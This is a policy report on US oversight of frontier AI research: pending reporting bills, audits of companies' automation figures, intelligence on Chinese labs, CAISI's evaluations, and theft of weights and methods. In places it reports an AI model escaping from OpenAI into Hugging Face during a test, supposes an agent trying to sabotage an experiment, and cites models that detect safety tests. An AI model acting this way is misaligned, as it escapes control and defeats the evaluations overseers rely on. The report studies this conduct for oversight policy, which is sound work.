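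The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security instead. If Congress passed both this bill and Moran's other one, a developer might have to report the same event to one department within seven days and to another within 15, in addition to reporting it to the states. To reduce the duplication, ARI proposes letting a federal filing satisfy any state rule that covers the same conduct and is no stricter.

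An office that receives filings needs people who can interpret them. In 2023 Mulani and Whittlestone thought that three people could run a voluntary pilot. Filings like Example AI's would need more people, because someone has to follow up on unusual figures. If the office is too small, reports will pile up unread, while developers can truthfully say that the government has the information.

### What the pending bills would tell the government

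Three serious frontier AI bills were under discussion in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ a great deal in what officials would learn about research, and several narrower bills would add to or overlap with them.

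| Proposal | What officials would receive | When | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (original) | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports; outside assessments of very large developers | Every 3 months; 72 hours; at least every 6 months | In House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Findings of on-site assessors who can see internal models | Continuing assessment | Outline published 19 November |
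| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations of models that need approval | Before release | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Findings of government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external use | Discussion draft |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of dangerous capabilities and incidents | 7 days | Introduced 25 June |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Companies' own figures on AI-driven research | When CAISI asks | Introduced |
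| AI Kill Switch Act | Reports of incidents outside testing | 15 days | In House Homeland Security Committee |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Assessments of frontier releases | Around release | Company proposal |

A useful test is whether each proposal would reveal that a company's research had doubled in speed without any accident.

Under the original FRONTIER Act, officials might find out indirectly. Large developers would summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, as in California, but they might not mention the speedup. Commerce could at least prescribe a format for these summaries, which California's law does not do. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses whether their safety measures are adequate. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if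 it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Faster research could easily lead to such a decision, but because the organisation's job is to judge safety measures, it might give the government its conclusion without the growth rate behind it.

The bill covers incidents much better than SB 53 does, because it counts theft of model weights and loss of control even if no one is hurt. The escape from OpenAI into Hugging Face would probably qualify as a loss of control, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

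Trahan's revised outline would bring outsiders closer to the research by having assessors work on site with access to internal models and staff, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The requirement would start at $5 billion of AI spending in three years, half the original threshold. An assessor who talks to researchers every week should notice if their work speeds up, though the outline directs the assessor's attention to controls on catastrophic risk.

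Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors describe this as a full licensing regime. Officials would get strong evidence about models intended for release, because companies would have to supply it to get approval. They might learn little about models a company keeps for its own researchers, unless the bill's evaluators also examine models that aren't being released.

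The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would give the government the most information. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could also require developers to keep growth in capabilities, or in the inputs to development, within set bounds. Enforcing those bounds requires measuring growth, so the power to limit research would also give the government regular data on its pace. Companies are likely to resist the draft for the same reason.

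The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced by Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, addresses the question most directly. It would let CAISI request developers' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work that AI completes without human review and the methods used to produce them (the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). It would also require official tests before deployment to measure whether a model can carry out AI research by itself. The bill attaches the requests to the voluntary agreements under which companies let CAISI test their models, so a company that objected to the requests might withdraw from its agreement.

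The AI Kill Switch Act would not reveal the speedup. It would also miss the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), but the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced the same week, would set up only a voluntary incident reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

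OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, appears to be a critique of OpenAI's plan. It describes private assessors who would examine frontier models and a requirement that depends on CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. The institute notes that the private assessors do not yet exist as an industry, and suggests that a government team could be quicker and more independent because there are only about five frontier companies to cover. Officials would learn little about research in progress from assessments of releases. In September, however, OpenAI called for companies to be legally required to track their research automation publicly, which would fill much of that gap.

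None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a package that might include it. Instead, Trahan published an outline of her own revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined and which had not become bill text by 26 November. The present Congress ends in early January, when every unpassed bill lapses and has to be reintroduced.

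Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu, who is joining the House leadership, is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. But Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so any reporting law will need President Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

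### Undefined terms and slow rules

A reporting requirement can go years without taking effect if the law leaves its key terms undefined. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, but it left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies and attacks were covered. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, so three and a half years after the law passed, companies still had no duty to report under it. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during a delay of three and a half years.

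The AI proposals carry a similar risk. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and the same trend would bring almost a sixfold increase in that time. ARI leaves its measurement rules and filing deadlines to the regulator. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules but does not define "loss of control".

Congress could avoid much of the delay by putting a rough definition and a simple form into the law, to apply until the regulator writes better ones. The first reports would be uneven, but they would give the regulator examples to work from, which the cybersecurity agency did not have under its own rule.

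The number of tasks that count as autonomous can depend heavily on how a report defines "autonomous". OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Fewer than half of those tasks would count as autonomous if a single intervention rules a task out, but nearly all of them might if the agent only has to do most of the work.

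The compute share has a similar problem, because it depends on what counts as autonomous work. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 H100e-hours planning an experiment and then launches a training run that uses 99,000. The share is 1% if only the agent's planning counts, and 100% if the training run counts too. A company could honestly report either figure, so a government would learn nothing from the difference between two companies that used different conventions.

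### Gaming the figures

Even with good definitions, companies will adjust their behaviour to look better on whatever the government measures. A developer that wanted to report less autonomy could have an employee click "approve" before each experiment. One that wanted a better review rate could assign staff to glance at thousands of trivial outputs and leave the difficult ones unreviewed.

Asking for several related numbers makes this harder. Example AI's filing would show that the approving employee completed a great many reviews in a few seconds each. Officials could also ask for a separate review rate for important outputs, such as changes to training code. And they can request counts and calculate the percentages themselves, so that a company cannot improve a ratio by redefining its denominator.

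This will not stop a determined company, and every extra number adds to the work of reporting. That work should be manageable for the companies ARI wants to cover. OpenAI and Anthropic already collect most of what a quarterly filing would need and published some of it in September. A smaller developer without such records would have more work to do, which is a good argument for a spending threshold.

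### Leaks and misuse by the government

ARI would keep the filings confidential, exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and match the security of the system to the sensitivity of the data. The public would get summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, along with a periodic government report that combines figures from all the companies. With so few companies reporting, even a combined figure can reveal an individual company's data. If three companies report and one already publishes its number, each of the other two can work out the other's.

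The original FRONTIER Act would spread copies more widely by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. If every state did so, a description of one company's most worrying unreleased model could end up in 50 more offices, some with far weaker security than a federal agency. Receiving both would give states a check on a federal regulator that ignored the reports, but they could get most of that benefit from the incident reports alone.

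The best protection against theft is to leave out of the report what officials do not need. Example AI's filing discloses how much compute its autonomous experiments used, but not their results. A foreign spy who stole the filing would learn that the company was automating quickly, which may be useful, but not how to do the same.

Companies may fear their own government as much as foreign spies. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly holds back models on unspecified criteria. An administration with a quarterly view of every company's progress could use it to pick favourites or to time a restriction to do the most damage. To guard against this, ARI would tie the government's powers to criteria in the law and limit how long emergencies can last. An order to halt development would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole scheme would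 end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI also promises that no developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. But a truthful filing could still prompt an inspection, and the inspectors might find that the company had broken its own safety rules. If Example AI had promised to review 3% of autonomous outputs, its filing would show that it had not. Under ARI's plan, a company in that position is still better off telling the truth, though its lawyers might disagree, because it would be penalized for a knowingly false figure but not for a mistake corrected in good faith.

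### Compulsory or voluntary research metrics

The Institute for Progress proposes fewer requirements to address the fear of misuse. Beyond risk management and incidents, it wants Congress only to encourage companies to publish metrics on the progress of AI research. Anyone, including academics and foreign governments, could then use the figures, and no agency would need new powers that a later administration might abuse.

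The September disclosures support part of this view. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed numbers without a law requiring it, and sooner than Congress could have passed one. But they chose different measures, so nobody can tell which company had automated more of its research. Companies can also change their minds about openness, as Meta and OpenAI seem to have done in 2025. ARI concludes that disclosure has to be mandatory and uniform.

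The disagreement is partly about which numbers are involved. A forecaster needs a few figures from every company, on the same definitions, for several years in a row, and voluntary publication is least likely to provide those. Most other information, such as how much each training method contributes to progress, is useful even if only one company publishes it. A law could therefore require a short confidential filing of the few figures and leave the other findings to voluntary papers. The institute would probably still object that an agency set up to collect a few figures would soon ask for many more.

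### Checking whether the reports are true

Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States, and pending proposals would add narrower rules. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit false statements in the reports that developers publish with each new model, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would have executives sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A personal signature makes it harder for an executive to blame a junior employee for a false number, but someone still has to discover that the number is false.

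Inspectors can check routine figures by sampling. Suppose they randomly select 1,000 of Example AI's experiments, with each experiment's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used, and read the logs to see whether a person or an agent ran each one. If agent-run experiments actually used 31% of the experiment compute, the sample estimate will usually be within three percentage points of that figure, and inspectors would almost certainly detect that a reported figure of 18% was wrong.

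The method works only if the logs exist and nobody has altered them. ARI would require developers to keep internal records at all times and would penalise those that didn't. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers and their assessors to keep assessment reports and the supporting material for at least five years. Inspectors could also compare the total compute recorded in the logs with a data centre's electricity use, which would reveal whether a large block of work was missing.

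Who employs inspectors affects how thorough they are. Under the original FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay their own assessors, though for the separate yearly audit they may not make payment depend on the result. An assessor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Trahan's revision would let Commerce assign assessors once enough are licensed. ARI proposes starting with government inspectors only. If a private industry develops, ARI would pass all fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an assessor's revenue could come from one developer, and rotate the teams.

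The White House is moving faster than Congress on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But under the September accord, auditors report to company boards, so officials may never see the findings.

Resident examiners would be able to keep up with quarterly filings. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, and a quarter lasts 13 weeks, so a team that came in from outside for each filing would barely finish one review before the next filing was due. Resident examiners would already know where the logs were and whom to ask. ARI models its inspection team on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest American banks. Examiners who spend years with the same company may come to share its views, so ARI also wants to rotate them.

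Sampling is a poor way to find a rare event that someone has hidden. If one of Example AI's five million autonomous outputs was an attempt to sabotage an experiment, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 0.02% chance of including it. An employee who saw the attempt, or was told to delete the record of it, is much more likely to reveal it.

That employee needs a way to report the problem and protection from being sacked. ARI's blueprint would protect whistleblowers by law and allow their reports to trigger an inspection. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the original bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The bill does let any member of the public report a safety incident to Commerce in confidence, so an employee could report an escaped model that way. But a false quarterly summary is not a safety incident, so an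 employee who knew about one would have no equivalent way to report it.

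## Intelligence on AI research in other countries

American reporting laws cannot make a laboratory in Beijing file a report. The federal rule proposed in 2024 would not have covered a Chinese company that trained its models in China, and the European Union's rules for developers apply only to models they put on the European market.

Chinese developers publish little that would fill the gap. SemiAnalysis found published safety-test results for only 31 of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The Chinese government can question its own developers, but it has little reason to pass the answers to Washington. American officials therefore depend on their intelligence agencies and on tests of the models that Chinese companies release.

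### Four ways to learn about a foreign laboratory

If a Chinese developer discovered a method for training models with half the compute, American officials could find out in several ways, but none is certain to work.

A human source is a person with access to information who agrees to pass it on, such as a researcher, a manager or a supplier. Human sources can explain things that aren't written down, such as what a company plans to do next or why a training run failed. But they usually know only what their jobs require. Someone who buys servers may know how many chips the company has but not that its researchers have found a new method. A source may also exaggerate, or secretly work for the other side.

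Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and data. Messages between researchers could contain the method behind a breakthrough, with dates and results. But encryption hides much of this traffic, and an analyst who does not know how companies train models could read about the breakthrough and miss its importance.

Satellite images can be used to roughly estimate a site's computing capacity, as at Horinger. Infrared images show heat, which suggests whether the machines are running. Neither kind of image would reveal the new method.

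If the company releases a model, officials can test how good it is, but the tests would not show how little compute it took to train. An agency that also knew the size of the training run, from a human source or an intercepted message, could work out that the company had become more efficient.

### What American agencies have said publicly

U.S. intelligence agencies give Congress a public summary of threats to the country each year. In the March 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. The agencies listed China's strengths as talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

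The section on AI is about a page long. It contains no estimate of how far behind China is, how much compute it has, or how much of their research Chinese developers have automated. The agencies gave figures on other secret subjects, such as the number of missiles that could reach the United States (more than 3,000 now, and over 16,000 by 2035). Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies have classified estimates on AI or lack good ones.

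Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, repeated the 2030 goal in a statement to the Senate (ODNI, 2026) but gave no measure of China's progress towards it. The Chinese government had announced its 2030 goal in a public plan in 2017, so the assessment's most specific claim about China's AI ambitions required no secret collection.

Tracking foreign AI laboratories is official US policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for monitoring "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications", as quoted by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). This work involves the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and two White House offices. The plan also calls for CAISI to study Chinese models.

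The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's 103 recommendations, counted CAISI's evaluations among the strongest public evidence of progress on national security, but found no public record of how other agencies use the results.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI downloads the weights of a Chinese model and runs it on cloud servers that CAISI controls, so it does not have to send its questions to the developer. It reproduces some of the developer's published scores to check that it has set the model up correctly. In its main tests of ability, it compares the model with leading American models that have some safeguards switched off.

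It then combines the results with a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

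In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private test) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Fixing real software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
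| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| School mathematics competition | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means its odds of solving a task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

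The result was stronger than those from CAISI's earlier tests. In November 2025, CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, July 2026) rated that model equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

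Later that month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders watching it. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, poorly defended network if someone gave it initial access.

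The institutes published these findings a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which gave defenders a little time to prepare. But the institutes had to work with less evidence, and they based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Both July assessments appeared even though the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop issuing public reports.

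### How reliable is the eight-month figure?

DeepSeek itself put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as American models that were two months old. Estimates of V4's lag therefore range from two to eight months.

CAISI's figure is more credible than the two-month one because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones that DeepSeek could not have trained on. However, outsiders cannot check whether the questions in the private tests are fair.

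The lag also depends on which subjects the tests cover. CAISI tested abstract puzzles, one of DeepSeek V4's weak points, in April but left them out of its assessment of GLM-5.2. That change may partly explain why the lag appeared to narrow from eight months to six. On the private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%, a difference within the margin of error.

The statistical method gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, but GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier at hacking than it was overall. An official preparing for cyberattacks should therefore use the four-month figure for hacking, even though it is based on fewer tests.

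Small choices in running a model can affect its score. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI also limited how much text models could process on some tasks, so a government willing to spend more might get better results from the same weights. Models may also detect that they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is mainly a problem for tests of safeguards, because a model that recognises a test could behave more safely than it would in ordinary use.

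Another reason for caution is that CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American AI abroad. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

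Even a perfect test would cover only models that Chinese companies release. If DeepSeek kept its best model for its own researchers, as Anthropic did for a time with some of its models, CAISI would have no weights to download.

### Two plans for better collection

The Institute for Progress proposed in August 2026 that the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collect more intelligence on Chinese AI executives, lead researchers, regulators and chip companies, and on the computer systems of Chinese AI laboratories. Staff from the three agencies would work on Chinese technology in one place, under the same leaders and on shared computer systems.

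The institute would also give analysts of Chinese technology across the intelligence agencies access to all the original intercepts and source reports. At present, an analyst might see only another agency's summary, and a reference to a new training method could be lost if the person who wrote the summary did not recognise it. The agencies would hire AI specialists from private companies to help interpret what they collect.

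The main purpose is indications and warning, in which analysts choose signs in advance and alert leaders when those signs appear. The institute wants warnings when Chinese AI poses an imminent risk, when someone evades chip export controls, and when a developer breaks a safety commitment. It does not list the signs to watch for, but for automated research, plausible ones would be a laboratory moving chips from serving customers to research, or suddenly restricting who may enter a building.

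Wider access to raw intelligence makes leaks more likely and more damaging. In 2023 a member of the Air National Guard with broad access to classified systems was arrested for posting secret documents online. A similar leak of intelligence on Chinese laboratories could expose the people supplying it. Sharing raw intercepts with specialists while hiding the identities of human sources would provide much of the benefit of wider access at lower risk.

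The institute also wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for. The agencies would combine human sources, intercepts, satellite and infrared images, and records of chip sales. The institute compares this to tracking the nuclear material that can fuel a bomb. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit some AI research, each would need to be confident that the other had no hidden data centres.

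Finding the chips would be a large job, because Horinger's estimated capacity is only about 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the national total. Learning what the chips were being used for would be even harder.

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, had made a broader proposal to the incoming administration in *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*. The paper criticized the agencies for still devoting most collection and analysis to traditional security threats. It recommended moving foreign technology up the government's official list of intelligence priorities, with some subjects in the top two tiers. It also recommended that the agencies regularly compare American and foreign capabilities and brief Congress and the public every year. The AI section of the 2026 threat assessment contains no such comparison.

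The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted its plan to get technology more money and attention, mainly so that the United States could compete economically. The Institute for Progress is more concerned with noticing danger early, and its plan would help analysts make better use of what the agencies collect.

The Special Competitive Studies Project also proposed a national open-source centre with at least 100 more staff. It argued that private researchers were already ahead of the agencies on subjects such as Chinese chip production. Epoch AI's work on Horinger supports that view. An open-source centre would probably be the quickest of these proposals to set up and the easiest for outsiders to assess. The public might never learn whether the president had ordered the Institute for Progress's plan, because the institute wants him to do so in a classified memorandum.

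### Legal limits on collection at home

American intelligence agencies have much less freedom to collect information about American developers than about foreign ones. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police and subpoena powers. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, limits how agencies may collect, keep and share information about "United States persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States, so the order protects OpenAI. It also protects a Chinese company's American subsidiary, unless a foreign government directs and controls the subsidiary.

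To wiretap an American for foreign intelligence, the US government normally needs a court order based on evidence that the person is working for a foreign power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act set looser rules for foreigners abroad. It let agencies obtain their communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person, but barred agencies from targeting Americans or anyone inside the United States.

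Agencies still pick up some Americans' messages by accident. If a researcher in Beijing emails a former colleague at Google, an agency that intercepts the email also gets the Google employee's side of the conversation. Special rules restrict how analysts may search for, use and share these messages. The Institute for Progress's plan would give more people access to raw intercepts, and all of them would need training in those rules.

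Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, barred agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. For example, an agency could study a new DeepSeek training method to assess a threat, but it could not seek out the method to help OpenAI compete.

These limits complicate any comparison between the two countries. Analysts cannot estimate America's lead without knowing what American companies have, and they are not allowed to spy on those companies to find out. They have to rely on consent, as when developers let the NSA test their models, or on legally required reports.

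### The Soviet atomic bomb

American intelligence faced a similar problem after 1945, when it tried to estimate how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the most probable date.

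On 3 September 1949, an American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, and scientists traced it to a bomb. On 20 September, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

The analysts had some good evidence, such as the discovery that a chemical factory in Soviet-occupied Germany was making purified calcium, which the Soviet programme needed to produce uranium metal. But they underestimated how much uranium ore the programme could obtain from Eastern Europe and Soviet territory, and believed that a shortage would hold it back. They also did not know how much Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime American project, had told Soviet intelligence about the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed.

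Estimates of Chinese AI could be wrong for the same two reasons. Chips limit developers much as analysts thought ore limited the Soviet programme. Developers could have more computing power than analysts estimate if they smuggle chips or rent computing abroad. A developer could also advance faster than its own research would suggest if it stole a rival's methods or copied a rival model's abilities through distillation.

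The comparison is limited because Chinese developers release new models every few months, while the Soviet Union revealed nothing until it exploded a bomb. Each release lets analysts correct their estimates before an error can grow for years.

### Exaggeration and surprise

Intelligence can also make a rival look stronger than it is. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If officials believe the lead is two months when it is eight, they may reject a three-month safety review that the country has time for.

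Qian thinks such errors are common, and that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use it to train larger models without more advanced chips. A few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing so in 2025.

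Others see a closer contest. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". As evidence, the article noted that Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models. A ranking taken just after a Chinese release makes the gap look smaller than it usually is. Qian's evidence is stronger, but it consists mainly of public facts and tests of released models, so it could not reveal a secret breakthrough.

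Underestimating a rival leaves less time to prepare. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress assumed that Chinese models were eight months behind and predicted that Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. That left about four months to strengthen cyber defences. If the lag was only four months, as CAISI found for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, such a model could already have existed when the institute published its forecast.

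More secret collection would not prevent every surprise. Many policymakers were unprepared for DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but Oliver Guest of IAPS points out that some public sources had noted the company's importance months earlier. Officials needed someone to read those sources and alert them. The March 2026 threat assessment described quantum computers as the danger to encryption, not the kind of AI that exposed weaknesses at two American companies nine months later. Spying on China would not have warned officials about research inside American companies.

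Officials can limit the harm from overestimating or underestimating China's progress by planning different measures around different dates. Fixing software flaws is worthwhile even if a dangerous Chinese model arrives late, so they should plan that work around the earliest plausible date. Cutting short safety tests to stay ahead of China could do serious harm if the threat is exaggerated, so officials should require much stronger evidence that the gap is closing before they do it.

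## Keeping AI research from rivals

Foreign governments and companies also collect information on American laboratories, and the US government wants to limit what they learn. This aim conflicts with collecting information at home, since each report a developer files is another document that a spy could steal. It also conflicts with openness, because outside forecasters and safety researchers need many of the same facts that rivals want.

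### What a rival could take

| What the developer protects | How it usually leaks | Main defences | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Intruders or insiders copy the files | Few people with access, encryption, limits on outgoing data | A finished model |
| Algorithms and training methods | Staff change jobs, talk or copy documents | Need-to-know rules, download logs, contracts | A cheaper way to build its own models |
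| Knowledge of progress | Announcements, leaks, visible changes in behaviour | Silence | A sense of which approaches are worth trying |
| Model outputs | Customers collect answers in bulk | Identity checks, monitoring, hiding the model's detailed reasoning | Some of the model's abilities |

A model's weights are the most complete thing a rival could steal, but the files are large. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold it to one megabit per second, a thief would need about 148 days to copy it, which gives security staff time to notice. A training method is easier to take, because it may fit on a page and a researcher can remember it when she changes jobs. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

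Stolen weights go out of date as better models appear, and the thief needs chips to run them. But a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

Knowledge of progress is the hardest of the four to hide, because even a halt in publication can reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their encryption findings on 5 December 2026, they withheld the methods. Any capable rival still learned from the announcement that AI can find such weaknesses, though it also gave defenders a reason to hurry.

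### Theft and distillation

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Starting in 2022, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He took designs for the computing systems used in AI research, not an AI model. The verdict came nearly four years after the copying began, and while it may deter other thefts, it could not recover the information.

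American companies accuse each other of similar conduct. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might have, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. That month, Google also reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning.

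Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Even if its count of 16 million exchanges is right, distillation could have supplied only a small part of their training data. At 1,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek says it used for V4-Pro. But distilled answers are more useful in later training, where relatively few good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools.

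### Export controls on knowledge and models

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. They define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and a company may need a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, to send controlled technology abroad. It may also need one to share the technology with a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the rules treat that as exporting the design to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners under this rule.

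These rules do little to protect AI training methods. Most are not on the control list, and the rules exempt information a company has already published.

The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of advanced closed models on the export control list for less than two years. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration formally rescinded the unenforced rule on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rescission also removed the control on weights.

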